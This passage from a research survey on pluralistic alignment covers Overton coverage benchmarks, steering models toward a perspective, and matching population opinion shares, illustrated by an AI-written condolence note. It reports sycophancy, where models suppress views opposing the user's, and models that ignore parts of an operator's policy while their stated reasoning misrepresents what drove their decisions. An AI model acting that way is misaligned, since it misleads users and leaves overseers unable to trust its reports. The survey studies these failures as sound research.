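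Telling the model what the user believed made it suppress opposing views. It also affected how well the model judged what other people thought. In one test on the conduct forum, GPT-4.1's accuracy at identifying which of two opinions had received more votes fell from 77.4% to 71.2% when the prompt included a user's belief.

The automatic checker made mistakes here too, agreeing with human raters on 80% of 100 test pairs. Most of its mistakes were accepting opinions as matches when they were on the same topic but subtly different. Mundada and colleagues argue that this affects all models equally, so comparisons between them remain valid. Lenient matching would still make the absolute coverage scores too high.

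The drop in coverage is an example of sycophancy, the tendency of models to agree with the user. *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (2026) reports a similar pattern in seven models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. When replying to the user, the models softened or withheld negative judgments that they made when evaluating the same opinion independently. Training may encourage sycophancy. *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* (2026) cites evidence that human raters sometimes prefer well-written agreement to a correct answer that disagrees with them, and that reward models trained on their choices sometimes score the agreement higher too.

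Evaluating a model's answers only in aggregate can also miss sycophancy. Suppose a model gives view A to clients who want to send the condolence note without a disclosure, and view B to people who are upset that they received one. Its answers together contain both views, but each user sees only one.

A reviewer of the PLURALEVAL paper raised a related problem. One of its experiments measured coverage across several answers to the same question, although a user normally reads only one. The same caution applies to *Evaluating Pluralism in LLMs through Latent Perspectives* (Majer, Šnajder and Tutek, 2026), which compared model-written book reviews with human ones from Goodreads. Some models covered nearly the full range of points that people made, although the rarer points remained underrepresented. But the paper measured coverage across a whole collection of reviews, so someone who reads only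 one may still see a narrow range.

### Can models tell views apart?

To present the range of reasonable views without repetition, a system must recognize when two statements express the same view. Nie, Omoomi and colleagues (2026) tested this ability in *PERSPECTRA*, using 762 opinions on 100 controversial topics from the debate website Kialo. They had GPT-4o rewrite each opinion in five ways, with Reddit comments as a guide to style. Because they knew which opinion each passage came from, they could create questions with known answers.

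In one task, 12 models read a paragraph made of several passages and counted the distinct opinions in it. The best model gave the right number 36% of the time, compared with 44% for people. On the 47 paragraphs that every model got wrong, 71.5% of the answers were too high. In one example, eight passages expressed only four opinions, and four of those passages made versions of the claim that schools harm students' mental health by enforcing conformity. Nie and colleagues think models often mistake a change in wording for a change in opinion.

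A model that makes this mistake could present view A of the condolence note five times and count them as five different views. A checker that makes the same mistake would give it credit for all five.

People scored low, and were off by about one opinion on average, roughly the same as the best models. This may be partly because some of Kialo's opinions overlap, such as "Trophy hunting helps conservation efforts" and "Trophy hunting benefits local communities". A passage about hunting fees that pay for both conservation and local communities could reasonably belong to either opinion. There may be no single correct number of views on a question, so any coverage score partly depends on how finely someone divided them.

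In another task, models had to say whether a paragraph mostly supported or opposed a proposal. The best model was right 76% of the time, compared with 86% for people. Models often went wrong when a passage conceded a point before rejecting it, for example by mentioning the health risks of cannabis and then arguing for legalization. Overton answers tend to contain many such concessions, so an automatic checker could easily credit them with the wrong view.

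These models were fairly old by late 2026, and newer ones may do better. Overlap between opinions would still be a problem for any checker.

### Training a model to cover more views

Developers can ask a model to present several views or train it to do so by default. In *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models*, Fu, Son and Bogunovic (2026) used reinforcement learning, which scores a model's answers and makes the model more likely to produce answers like those that scored well. Their method, OP-GRPO, compares several answers to the same question and reinforces those that score above the group's average.

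Each answer lists its perspectives and then summarizes them in ordinary prose. Its score is the sum of three parts:

- **Coverage:** the share of a reference list of views that the answer matches.
- **Uniqueness:** the number of distinct perspectives in the answer divided by the total number it lists.
- **Format:** a small bonus for following the required layout.

Coverage counts five times as much as uniqueness. Each perspective can match only one view on the reference list, so a vague sentence can't count as a match for several views.

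When the researchers removed the uniqueness reward, the answers kept getting longer during training because the model could raise its coverage by writing more, as the formula predicts. With the uniqueness reward, the length stabilized without an explicit limit. But giving uniqueness the same weight as coverage made the model cover much less.

The uniqueness reward stops a model from repeating itself, but it doesn't measure validity. Suppose an answer about the condolence note gives views A, B and C and adds that machines are incapable of deception. Uniqueness stays at 1 because that claim differs from the other three. Coverage also stays at 1, so neither score penalizes the model for including a view that nobody holds.

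After training, a small model, Qwen3-8B, scored 47.2 out of 100 on the researchers' own test without being asked for multiple views. Before training, it scored 27.3 even when asked for them. The much larger GPT-5.4 scored 39.2 when asked.

The advantage over GPT-5.4 disappeared on an adapted version of OvertonBench with an automated judge. The trained model scored 0.43, up from 0.34 before training, and GPT-5.4 scored 0.44. Training therefore helped with views from a different source, but part of the larger gain probably came from learning what the reference lists tend to contain. A model wrote those lists, and people then reviewed them.

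GPT-5.4 is much more recent than the models in the original survey, and its prompt explicitly asked for a range of views. It still satisfied fewer than half of the groups, according to the judge. The survey's low scores therefore can't be entirely due to older models or to prompts that didn't ask for several views.

### False balance and long answers

Critics often object that presenting several views creates false balance by making a weak or rare position look as credible as a strong or popular one. Unweighted coverage encourages this because it counts every view in the Overton window equally. In an extreme example from OvertonBench, participants fell into 13 groups on a question about gay conversion, and three of the models covered just two of them. Those two groups contained 82% of the participants. About 60 people answered each question, so the other eleven groups had roughly one member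 each, and a response would have had to satisfy all of them to get full marks.

One reply is that the window should exclude such views. Requiring a minimum level of support would remove most of them, and Overton pluralism doesn't apply at all when a question has a verifiable answer. But it can be hard to tell which questions have one. *Do LLMs Acknowledge Disputed Facts?* tests four models on 1,139 factual claims from the database Wikidata where the answer depends on which authorities a person recognizes. None of the models reliably mentioned the dispute, so models can also make the opposite mistake of presenting a disputed claim as settled.

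Another reply is that an answer can say how common each view is. For the condolence note, it could report the 60/30/10 split. This is better than a plain list, but none of the coverage formulas measure whether an answer does this. Weighted coverage rewards an answer for including a popular view, whether or not it says the view is popular. An answer that described opinion on the note as evenly divided would still get full marks. Models would also have to estimate the proportions correctly, and GPT-4.1 became worse at judging popularity once it had information about what the user believed.

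A view's popularity also doesn't show how strong the argument for it is. If most people misunderstand how the agent wrote the note, reporting that most people see no deception could give their view more credibility than it deserves. A good answer would give the main reason for each view as well as the share of people who hold it, so that readers can judge the reasons.

A model can appear unbiased without covering the range of reasonable views. For example, a bland, centrist answer may avoid offending anyone while representing almost nobody's views. Poole-Dayan and colleagues compared their results with a separate study in which people judged the political slant of the same models. Models with higher coverage tended to seem more slanted. The correlation was moderate (−0.41) and based on only seven models, so it is weak evidence of a real trade-off.

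The other practical objection is length. OvertonBench found 17 groups on defunding the police and 19 on firing government workers. An answer that explained 19 positions would be tedious, and many readers wouldn't finish it. Someone who has just received a condolence note and asks whether it was deceptive probably doesn't want an essay.

The definition of Overton pluralism lets an answer combine related views as long as the people who hold them would still recognize their own. The results of OP-GRPO also suggest that models can cover more views without writing ever longer answers. In conversation, a model can give the main views first and offer to explain the rest. All of these approaches omit or merge something, and weighted coverage is a reasonable way to choose what to keep, because it favors the views that the most people hold. This puts people with unusual views at a disadvantage, although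 Overton pluralism was partly meant to protect them.

### Who decides what is reasonable?

The most serious objection is that every coverage score treats some list of views as the correct one, and the lists in this research come from very different sources. Paid survey participants in one country supplied the views for OvertonBench, Reddit users supplied them for WildSCOPE, and a model proposed them for OP-GRPO. Wu and Bodhwani point out that the result depends on who suggested the views, who judged them relevant or defensible, and what happened when those judges disagreed.

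OvertonBench quotes the definition of a reasonable answer but hardly applies it. Every group of participants counted, including groups with a single member. This keeps the researchers' own opinions from influencing which views are included, but it also means that the benchmark measures coverage of the views people hold, whether or not those views are reasonable.

One reviewer of PLURALEVAL objected that the method treated a view with a few supporters almost the same as a much more popular one, although the idea of an Overton window is about what the public accepts. Mundada and colleagues replied that AI researchers now use the term for the set of reasonable answers, without weighting them by popularity. They are right about the definition, but their list of views came from what people posted and voted for on Reddit, which is evidence of what those people accept and doesn't show that the views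 are reasonable.

Fu and colleagues define the window as the perspectives that are socially acceptable at a given time, and also describe those perspectives as defensible. Acceptable and defensible views often overlap, but they can differ greatly. A survey of American voters in 1800 would have put the defense of slavery inside the window and might have left votes for women outside it. A system with full coverage and perfect validity would then have presented the defense of slavery as a reasonable view and might have omitted support for votes for women.

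Poole-Dayan and colleagues acknowledge that the Overton window depends on context, and they recommend updating benchmarks as public debate changes. Updating keeps a system current, but the system would also follow public opinion if opinion got worse. If many people learn about an issue from systems that present only accepted views, those systems could make it harder for new views to gain acceptance.

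There is still a good case for using public opinion, because other people can check a survey, repeat it, or criticize its sample. If a developer decides privately which views are defensible, users may never learn which ones it excluded. For example, a developer that sells agents that write condolence notes could remove view B from the window for that reason and say it had judged the view unreasonable.

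The definition by Sorensen and colleagues lets views qualify on their evidence, which solves only part of the problem. View C could stay in the window despite a 15% threshold, but a popular but indefensible view would still qualify through its support. To exclude that view, a developer would have to use one of the further restrictions the definition allows and explain why.

Researchers could also ask the 100 people which views of the condolence note, other than their own, a reasonable person might hold. Perhaps only ten people hold view C but 85 consider it reasonable. Perhaps most of the people who hold view A think view B is a simple misunderstanding of how agents work. The answers would distinguish how many people hold a view from how reasonable it seems to those who reject it. This approach resembles Gallie's condition that each side of a genuine dispute has some appreciation of the other's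 criteria.

The second question would have helped less in 1800, when many voters would have called the defense of slavery reasonable even if they opposed it. A survey can't correct a mistake that nearly all its respondents share. Developers who want a range of defensible views also have to examine the arguments for each view, publish their reasons for including or excluding it, and let people outside the company challenge the result.

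## What does adopting a specified perspective require?

A steerable system is told which view to follow, so it doesn't need a list of every reasonable view. But the instruction may be too vague to settle the case, and a model may react to it without following it faithfully. The person who gives the instruction may also be the wrong person to decide.

### How much does an instruction settle?

People can specify a principle, an ethical theory, a role, a group, an organization's policy or an entire charter. The table shows what some of these would mean for the condolence note.

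| Instruction | Verdict on the note | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| "Never create a false impression of authorship" | Not allowed | Very little |
| "Do whatever causes the least suffering" | Depends on the recipient | How she would react, now or if she found out later |
| "Act as the client's secretary would" | Probably allowed | Whether a secretary may send a letter that the employer hasn't read |
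| "Follow our company's past decisions" | Depends on the decisions | Which past cases resemble this one |
| "Judge as a typical citizen would" | Unclear | The original 60/30/10 disagreement |

The rule about authorship settles the case because its writer had already sided with view B. It would also forbid all letters that a secretary drafts and an employer signs, which the writer may not have intended.

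Telling the model to minimize suffering replaces most of the dispute about a word with a factual question about how the recipient would feel. The model may guess wrong, but learning more about her would help.

The instruction to answer as a typical citizen doesn't settle how to handle disagreement among citizens. It could mean giving the most common answer, view A, or answering as a randomly chosen citizen would, which would produce view B about 30% of the time. Sorensen and colleagues suggest that an Overton window may be more suitable when members of a specified population disagree, but the system would then be presenting all three views again.

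### Methods of steering

The easiest way to steer a model is to describe the perspective in the prompt. A developer might write, "You believe that people who receive a letter are entitled to know who composed it." Anyone can change a prompt without retraining the model, but the model has to infer what the description implies for each case.

Examples give the model more information about a perspective. The developer could show the model how people who hold view B judged a ghostwritten speech, a florist's card and an automated birthday message. Wu and Bodhwani consider recorded judgments better evidence than a label such as "elderly" or "Indonesian", which leaves the model to rely on whatever it already associates with the word. They also point out that people can only choose among the options they see. If nobody offered "it depends on the recipient" as an answer, the examples will not reflect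 view C.

Training builds the perspective into the model. Among the methods that Wu and Bodhwani survey, Group Preference Optimization trains a model on feedback from particular groups, and PlurVA-LLM trains one to adjust to a specified country, with China, Indonesia and Sri Lanka as its cases. The effects of training last longer than those of a prompt, and training can use far more judgments, but the model also retains any mistakes in those judgments, such as a mislabeled group.

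A developer can also build a separate reward model for each perspective. A reward model for view B would predict how highly people with that view would rate an answer. The developer could use it to train the main model or to pick the best of several drafts. Sorensen and colleagues suggest also using such reward models to measure faithfulness. But if the developer trains and tests a system with the same reward model, the test won't reveal the reward model's errors about view B, because the system will have learned the same errors.

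Some methods let people set weights on competing goals instead of naming a perspective. A client might put 80% of the weight on candor and 20% on comfort. The agent then knows how much candor matters, but not whether it lacks candor to leave out who wrote a condolence note.

### Movement and fidelity

A model that changes its answers after an instruction hasn't necessarily adopted the right perspective. Wu and Bodhwani recommend measuring how far the model is from the relevant people before and after steering:

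Δ = D(P₀, P_H) − D(P_S, P_H)

P_H is the distribution of answers among the people, P₀ is the model's distribution without steering, and P_S is its distribution with steering. D measures the distance between two distributions. A common choice is total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the shares. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap. If Δ is positive, steering brought the model's answers closer to the people's.

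Suppose a survey of recently bereaved people finds that 40% hold view A, 45% hold view B and 15% hold view C. A developer tries two prompts to make a model answer as these people would. The first contains only the instruction "answer as a recently bereaved person", and the second adds examples of bereaved people's judgments.

| | A | B | C | Distance from bereaved people | Distance from unsteered model |
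|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bereaved people | 40% | 45% | 15% | 0 | 0.50 |
| Unsteered model | 90% | 5% | 5% | 0.50 | 0 |
| Label only | 5% | 90% | 5% | 0.45 | 0.85 |
| Label and examples | 50% | 40% | 10% | 0.10 | 0.40 |

The label alone shifted the model's answers more than twice as far as the label with examples, but its Δ is only 0.05, compared with 0.40 for the label with examples. The label alone replaced an exaggerated preference for view A with an exaggerated preference for view B. A researcher who looked only at how much the answers changed would have picked the label alone, which was the worse prompt.

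This calculation requires a distribution of human answers, but Wu and Bodhwani note that a role or a value needs a different kind of evidence. To test the instruction about the secretary, for example, researchers could ask experienced secretaries what they would send without checking with their employer.

A convincing test also needs controls. The result should hold when researchers reword the instruction, for example by replacing "recently bereaved" with "someone who lost a relative this year". If the answers change a lot, the model may be reacting to particular words. Researchers should also check that steering hasn't damaged unrelated abilities.

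Another control uses questions on which the groups barely differ. Bereaved people and everyone else would presumably agree that forging a client's signature on a bank form is deceptive. If steering makes the model more lenient or more severe about the forgery, it has introduced a difference that the groups don't have.

### Stereotypes

The main danger of steering by group is that the model will invent or exaggerate differences between groups. In the example above, the group holds three substantial views, but the model almost always gives view B when prompted with the group's label. Sorensen and colleagues warn that broad attributes can hide differences among the people they describe. They suggest that some evaluations should combine attributes, since a bereaved funeral director may see the condolence note differently from other bereaved people and from other funeral directors.

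Chance variation can also look like a real difference when a group has few respondents. Wu and Bodhwani say that researchers can make such estimates more stable by borrowing information from larger groups, provided they state their assumptions. Asking a model to imagine more people doesn't solve the problem, because a thousand invented profiles may all sound plausible without showing how common any view is.

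Models can also make groups look too similar. Suppose 30% of people in one country and 40% in another hold view B. A model that gives 10% and 60% caricatures the countries, while a model that gives 35% for both erases the difference between them. The second model is off by only five percentage points in each country, so it would look good if each country were measured separately. Wu and Bodhwani therefore recommend also checking whether a model preserves the differences between countries.

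They think demographic labels are most defensible for defining a population and checking results, not for assuming what its members believe. When the aim is to apply a perspective, developers can often state the view itself instead of using a label. For example, the instruction "Treat undisclosed AI authorship as deceptive" doesn't require guessing what bereaved people think.

### Similar accuracy, different policies

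Organizations often want a model to apply their own policy, and much of that policy may exist only as a record of past decisions. Weller and Barkett (2026), in *Whose Alignment?*, tested whether models weigh the facts of a case as an organization does. A model that reaches the same verdicts as the organization for different reasons may decide an unusual case differently.

The researchers used a statistical model to estimate how much each feature of a case affected an organization's decisions, and did the same for each AI model. They then compared the two lists of weights using cosine similarity:

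cos θ = (β_org · β_LLM) / (‖β_org‖ ‖β_LLM‖)

A cosine similarity of 1 means two sets of weights give every feature the same relative weight, 0 means they are unrelated, and −1 means they are opposed. Suppose a company deciding whether to disclose AI authorship gives a weight of 3 to whether the recipient would mind and 1 to the length of the letter. A model that reverses these weights has a cosine similarity with the company of (3 × 1 + 1 × 3) / 10 = 0.6. If the recipients who would mind usually get the longest letters, the company and the model will still agree most of the time, but they will disagree about a short condolence note to someone who would mind a great deal.

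One of the two studies used 1,000 decisions by the European Court of Human Rights about the right to a fair trial. Without guidance, the ten models' similarity to the court ranged from −0.21 to 0.84, and neither price nor general benchmark scores predicted it. Weller and Barkett then told the models which features were strong, moderate or weak indicators in the court's past decisions. This raised GPT-5.4-nano's similarity by 0.91 and Claude Haiku 4.5's by 0.68. Models that weighted the features more like the court did were also much more accurate (r = 0.85).

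The other study used a well-known set of German consumer credit decisions, where the link between weights and accuracy was unreliable. DeepSeek-v3.2 approved 5.5% of applicants and was right 52.5% of the time, while GPT-5.4-mini approved 68% and was right 48.3% of the time. Accuracy alone would have hidden how different their policies were. But half of the applicants in the test were good risks, so a coin flip would have done about as well. All five models also had weights almost unrelated to the bank's. The result therefore doesn't show that models can apply a policy badly and still perform well.

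When told the bank's policy, the models gave more weight to financial features, such as the applicant's checking account and the length of the loan. But they did not give more weight to sex and marital status, and four of the five gave less weight to whether the applicant was a foreign worker, although the bank had relied on these attributes. Weller and Barkett could not tell whether the models departed from the policy because it was discriminatory or because they are poor at adopting any unfamiliar policy.

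If the model was resisting the instruction to adopt a perspective, many people would welcome that, but it means a model can follow the parts of an instruction it finds acceptable and ignore the rest. Asking the model to explain itself may not reveal this. Claude Haiku 4.5 rated foreign-worker status as highly important in 56.8% of cases, but the attribute had little influence on its decisions.

### Can a model hold a perspective?

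Steering is of little use if a model's verdict depends on how someone words the case. In *Moral Competence Before Moral Content*, Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans (2026) tested nine models for this dependence, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4. The models acted as agents in three scenarios that each had two defensible options. In one, a customer asked a financial company's agent about the company's data policies. The company had told the agent to be helpful but to link to the privacy policy instead of answering directly.

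The researchers wrote five versions of each scenario that differed only in wording, varied the stakes across five levels, and ran each combination 100 times. In the worst case, rewording alone changed how often a model chose an option by 99 percentage points. For eight of the nine models, the largest change was more than 50 points. An agent that behaved like this might disclose its authorship when a client asks for "a condolence note" but not when the client asks for "a few words of sympathy".

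Success in one scenario also didn't predict success in another. On a combined score from 0 to 1, Gemini 2.5 Pro got 0.99 in a scenario about a chemical spill but 0.21 in the one about data policies. But as the stakes rose, the models' choices in most cases either changed in one direction or stayed the same, so they were not simply random.

Some models held a firm position in the data-policy scenario. Claude Sonnet 4.6 nearly always answered the customer directly, while Kimi K2.6 followed the company's preference for the link 85% to 90% of the time. Both scored high because the test rewards consistency regardless of position.

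A firm position can also make a model harder to steer. In some versions, the company's legal team said that the internal documents contained errors, and the customer asked to read the policy online. Everyone now agreed that the agent should send the link, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 sometimes gave the details anyway. Across all the versions in which the right choice was clear, it made that choice only about 72% of the time. GPT-5.4 always made it, but was unpredictable when the instructions left room for judgment. A steerable system must apply a perspective consistently and change it when someone with the authority to do so gives a new instruction.

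Three scripted scenarios can't show how common these failures are, and the strongest models of late 2026 may do better. The researchers also didn't assign the models an explicit moral perspective, which might have made them more consistent. When He and colleagues gave five judges the same interpretive strategy, the judges generally disagreed less. The failures in the three scenarios still give developers good reason to test a steered model on several wordings of the same case before relying on it.

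### What the developers' charters allow

Developers decide who may steer their models and how far. *Claude's Constitution*, a charter by Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues that Anthropic published in January 2026, gives the most trust to Anthropic, then to operators (the businesses and developers who build products with the model), and then to users. Operators can change the model's default behavior within Anthropic's limits, and users can change it within the operators' limits.

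For example, the model normally gives balanced perspectives on controversial topics, but the operator of a debate-practice site can turn this off. A user can ask for harsh feedback. Nobody can authorize help with weapons capable of mass casualties. Only the user can waive some other protections. An operator can't make the model deny being an AI to a user who sincerely asks, but a user can set up a role-play in which it claims to be human.

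Askell and colleagues want each ethical term to mean "whatever it normally does when used in that context", unless they specify otherwise. The model should draw on how people use these terms, argue about them and apply them to particular cases. This works well when a term clearly applies, but in borderline cases people disagree about how to use the term itself.

The charter's honesty rules define deception as trying to create false beliefs that people haven't consented to and wouldn't consent to if they understood what was happening. For the condolence note, this comes close to view C, since the verdict depends on whether the recipient would accept not knowing who wrote it. But the honesty rules cover only the model's own sincere assertions, and a note in the client's name is arguably the client's assertion. In that case, the rules on avoiding harm apply instead. Under those rules, the model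 must not produce "deceptive" material, so the verdict again depends on the disputed word.

The charter also limits what steering can change. Askell and colleagues write that operators and users provide context that changes which action is best, but don't change the standards for judging the model's behavior. So a client who says "it's fine not to mention the AI" tells the agent what the client wants without changing what "deceptive" means.

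OpenAI revised its charter in October 2026. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to understand human values to use good judgment when their instructions don't cover a situation. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI sets the boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the model's work within both. The revision also adds a default of following relevant social norms.

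That default would help with the condolence note only if there were a settled norm, but people haven't had long to form expectations about AI agents that write and send letters on their own. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) makes the related criticism that many of the new examples have answers that are already obvious for several reasons, so they don't show a model what to do in difficult cases.

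### Who should hold the controls?

The strongest objection to steering is that it gives the contested choice to whoever can write the instructions. A client who wants to seem thoughtful will usually prefer view A. A company that sells the agent may prefer it too, because a disclosure makes the product less appealing. The recipient has the most reason to care about being deceived, but she is neither an operator nor a user, so under Anthropic's charter the model should consider her interests but doesn't have to follow her instructions.

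*Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (LaCroix, 2026) describes a similar pattern in predictive policing, where the communities a system affects most have the least access to correcting it. LaCroix concludes that alignment is mainly a question of governance, which includes deciding whether a system is aligned enough, for whom, and with what tradeoffs. Even a model that follows its instructions perfectly can work against the interests of people who had no part in writing them.

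One defense of steering is that somebody always chooses the agent's perspective. Without an instruction, the developer determines through training how the agent treats the note, and the client may not know there was a choice. Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026) argue in *Positive Alignment* that users and communities should be able to decide what goals a system pursues, and warn against giving one institution control over moral questions. They distinguish guidance that people have authorized from goals that others impose on them.

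This defense works best when the person steering bears the consequences. The parents who asked whether a film is "appropriate" can each set a standard for their own children. But when a client authorizes an agent to follow view A, the recipient hasn't agreed to it.

A developer could reduce this problem by tying the agent's behavior to a role. People who disagree about ethics may still agree on what a translator or a secretary owes to others, and they can rely on those expectations when dealing with a stranger. A role can also protect people who have no say in the instructions. One of the comparisons Askell and colleagues use is a contractor who builds what clients want but won't violate the safety codes that protect others.

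Existing roles are hard to apply to an AI agent because they were shaped around people. Nobody minds that a secretary drafted a letter, partly because the employer normally reads it before signing. An agent that writes and sends a note without the client reading it doesn't fit that role. Someone would have to decide what the new role requires, which raises the same dispute about the note.

Another approach is to let the public choose the principles. In a 2023 project called Collective Constitutional AI, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, asked about 1,000 Americans to propose principles for a chatbot and vote on them. They trained a model on the principles that had broad support. A process like this gives a say to people who will receive condolence notes as well as those who will send them, and outsiders can examine how the principles were chosen.

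But Wu and Bodhwani caution that a collectively written constitution doesn't necessarily preserve the disagreement among the people who wrote it. Voters also tend to agree most easily on general principles. All 100 people in the survey might vote for "do not deceive" and then split 60/30/10 over the note. To settle such cases, the public would have to vote on specific rules, such as whether an agent must disclose that it wrote a personal letter, and those who lost would need a way to reopen the question.

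## What does matching population frequencies require?

Under distributional pluralism, the system only has to reproduce the public's 60/30/10 split between views A, B and C on the condolence note. The public doesn't have to settle the question, and nobody has to choose a perspective. Test results can depend on which population researchers choose, what they ask it, how they find the model's own shares, and how they measure the gap between those shares and the population's.

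### Which people, and which question?

Suppose half of the 100 people have sent notes through an assistant and half have recently received such a note. The senders split 80/10/10 between the three views and the recipients split 40/50/10, which gives 60/30/10 overall. A developer that surveys its own users might reach nine senders for every recipient. With the same views in each group, the overall split in the survey would be 76/14/10.

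Wu and Bodhwani write a population's shares as a weighted sum over its groups:

P_H(y | x) = Σ w_g P_H(y | x, g)

The weight w_g sets how much group g counts. Weighting by headcount describes the population as it is. Equal weights keep large groups from dominating small ones, but the result then depends on how the groups are defined. If the developer splits the senders into private clients and businesses, both with the same views, senders make up two of the three groups and the target moves to 67/23/10.

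The shares also depend on how the question is worded and which answers it offers. Someone might say that the agent didn't deceive the recipient but should still have disclosed its role, so "Was this deceptive?" and "Should the agent have told her?" would produce different shares. If the survey doesn't offer view C as an answer, the ten people who hold it have to pick A or B, or skip the question.

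The model should get the same question and options as the people it is compared with. Because the format may affect how well the model's answers match theirs, *Effects of Answer Format Variation on Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) compares closed questions, rating scales and open questions. In *Emulate or Estimate?* (2026), models answer in their own words, as if in an interview, and another model sorts each reply into a category. The sorting agreed with an expert's at 0.66, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, so it adds some error.

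### Three ways to find a model's shares

Before a model writes a word, it assigns a probability to every word it could write next, so researchers can ask a multiple-choice question and read off the probabilities of "A", "B" and "C". They can also sample answers, either by asking the question many times or by telling the model to write, say, 30 answers in one response. Or they can ask the model what percentage of people would give each answer.

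These methods can give very different results for the same model. In *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models*, Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto (2024) asked five models to reproduce the answers of particular groups, such as Democrats or the people of a given country. The questions covered political opinions, global issues and interest in books. GPT-4's average total variation distance from the real groups was 0.550 with option probabilities, 0.278 with strings of 30 answers and 0.229 with stated percentages. Giving every option an equal share, which requires no information about the group, would have scored 0.363, better than GPT-4's option probabilities.

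Most of that error came from overconfidence. When the researchers mathematically flattened GPT-4's option probabilities, the distance fell from 0.550 to 0.273. In a simpler test that showed the same weakness, they told a model how often a biased coin lands heads and asked it to simulate a flip. Its option probabilities were far from the given frequency, while the percentages it stated and the strings of 30 flips it generated were much closer.

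*Speak vs. Know* (2026) explains the gap by saying that stated percentages match the shape of the distribution of human opinion, while option probabilities reflect what the model itself would answer. A model could correctly state that people split 60/30/10 on the condolence note and still answer "not deceptive" every time.

Distributional pluralism is about the answers a system gives. A system that can accurately state what percentage of people hold each view has the knowledge it would need to meet this target, but it may not answer in those proportions. Meister and colleagues mention that a separate program could turn the knowledge into behavior by drawing an answer at random according to the stated percentages. This doesn't settle whether a system should choose its verdicts at random.

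### Measuring the gap

Total variation distance is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of shares. It equals the smallest share of the model's answers that would have to change to match the people's. If people split 60/30/10 across views A, B and C, a model that always gives view A has a distance of (0.4 + 0.3 + 0.1) / 2 = 0.4. A model with shares of 70/30/0 has a distance of 0.1, but it never gives view C. Wu and Bodhwani therefore recommend also checking whether a model has dropped any answer that people give.

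Jensen-Shannon distance reacts more strongly to a missing answer. It compares the people's shares P and the model's shares Q with their midpoint M:

KL(P‖M) = Σ P(y) log₂ (P(y) / M(y))

JS distance = √( ½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M) )

The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence is larger when one set of shares approximates another less well. If the model always gives view A, the midpoint between its shares and the population's is 80/15/5. The two KL values are 0.15 and 0.32, which average 0.24, and the distance is the square root of that average, 0.49. With base-2 logarithms, the distance runs from 0 for identical shares to 1 for no overlap.

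| Model's shares of A/B/C | Total variation distance | Jensen-Shannon distance |
|---|---|---|
| 60/30/10 | 0 | 0 |
| 50/40/10 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| 70/30/0 | 0.10 | 0.23 |
| 100/0/0 | 0.40 | 0.49 |

The splits 50/40/10 and 70/30/0 have the same total variation distance from the target, but the Jensen-Shannon distance is more than twice as large for 70/30/0, which omits view C. Some papers instead report Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is the square of the distance, so a divergence of 0.24 and a distance of 0.49 describe the same gap.

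Neither measure accounts for the order of the answers. On a scale from "not deceptive" to "very deceptive", a model whose answers are one step off should arguably be penalized less than one whose answers are at the opposite end. Researchers often use Wasserstein distance for such scales because it also measures how far along the scale the model's answers would have to move to match the population's.

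Small samples limit what any of these measures can show. If 10% of 100 respondents hold view C, the share in the wider population could plausibly be anywhere from about 6% to 17%. Sampling also affects estimates of the model's distribution. With only 30 sampled answers, even a system that followed 60/30/10 perfectly would appear to miss by about 0.09 on average, almost as much as a system that never gives view C.

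### Errors that cancel out

A model can match a population's overall frequencies exactly and still make large errors within groups. In an example by Wu and Bodhwani, two equal-sized groups have probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 of giving a particular answer, and the model swaps them. Its total variation distance is 0 overall but 0.6 within each group.

The same could happen with the condolence note. A model that gives senders the answers recipients would give, and vice versa, still produces 60/30/10 overall, but its distance within each group is 0.4. A model that ignores who is asking and gives everyone the 60/30/10 mix also has a perfect overall score, but its distance within each group is 0.2. Measuring each group separately reveals both problems, but each estimate is then based on 50 people instead of 100.

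### What post-training does to the shares

Training a model only to predict text pushes it somewhat toward matching the public, because predicting answers that are common among internet users often improves its score. Post-training, the later stage that teaches a model to follow instructions and norms, changes what earns a high score. If raters prefer view A by a small margin on average, a model can earn the highest average rating by always giving view A.

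Sorensen and colleagues tested this in 2024 by comparing models before and after post-training. They used a personality questionnaire and questions from international opinion surveys, for which the target populations were people in the United States, Japan and Germany. Post-training moved the models further from the human answers in 23 of 24 comparisons. Gemma 7B's Jensen-Shannon distance from the US answers, for example, rose from 0.36 to 0.52. The exception was GPT-3 on the personality questionnaire, and the researchers could not confirm that the two GPT-3 versions were the same model before and after post-training.

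The human answers from Japan and the United States were only 0.26 apart. Even before post-training, every model was further from both countries than the countries were from each other, and post-training made the match worse.

Lake, Choi and Durrett (2024), in *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, replied that much of the variety had moved from differences between answers into the individual answers. They asked Llama 2 each of 434 controversial yes-or-no questions five times and had GPT-4 classify each answer as "yes", "no", "both" or "other". Before post-training, the model mostly answered yes or no. Afterwards, it presented both sides much more often, and its five answers to a question agreed more often. The answers also became about eleven times longer, and most of what they left out from the earlier version's answers was unhelpful.

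This defense of post-training works well when someone reads the answer, although presenting two sides doesn't cover the whole Overton window, as the low scores on OvertonBench show. It doesn't help an agent that must choose whether to send the condolence note with or without a disclosure. Even if post-training taught the model to discuss disagreement in long answers, the model could still give the same short verdict every time.

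### Moral verdicts

Russo, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, tested such verdicts on 1,618 personal dilemmas from the Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. The dataset has 51,776 human judgments, about 32 per dilemma. The researchers had a model rewrite the posts so that other models would be less likely to recognize them from training. They asked each model for as many judgments as people had given.

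With only two possible verdicts, "acceptable" and "unacceptable", total variation distance is the difference between the share of people who chose "acceptable" and the share of model answers that did. GPT models were off by about 0.25 on average and Claude models by about 0.28. Pooling the answers of all ten models reduced the gap to 0.22. The models did well when people agreed. On the most divided dilemmas, the GPT models were off by about 0.34, because they often gave nearly all their answers to one verdict, usually "acceptable".

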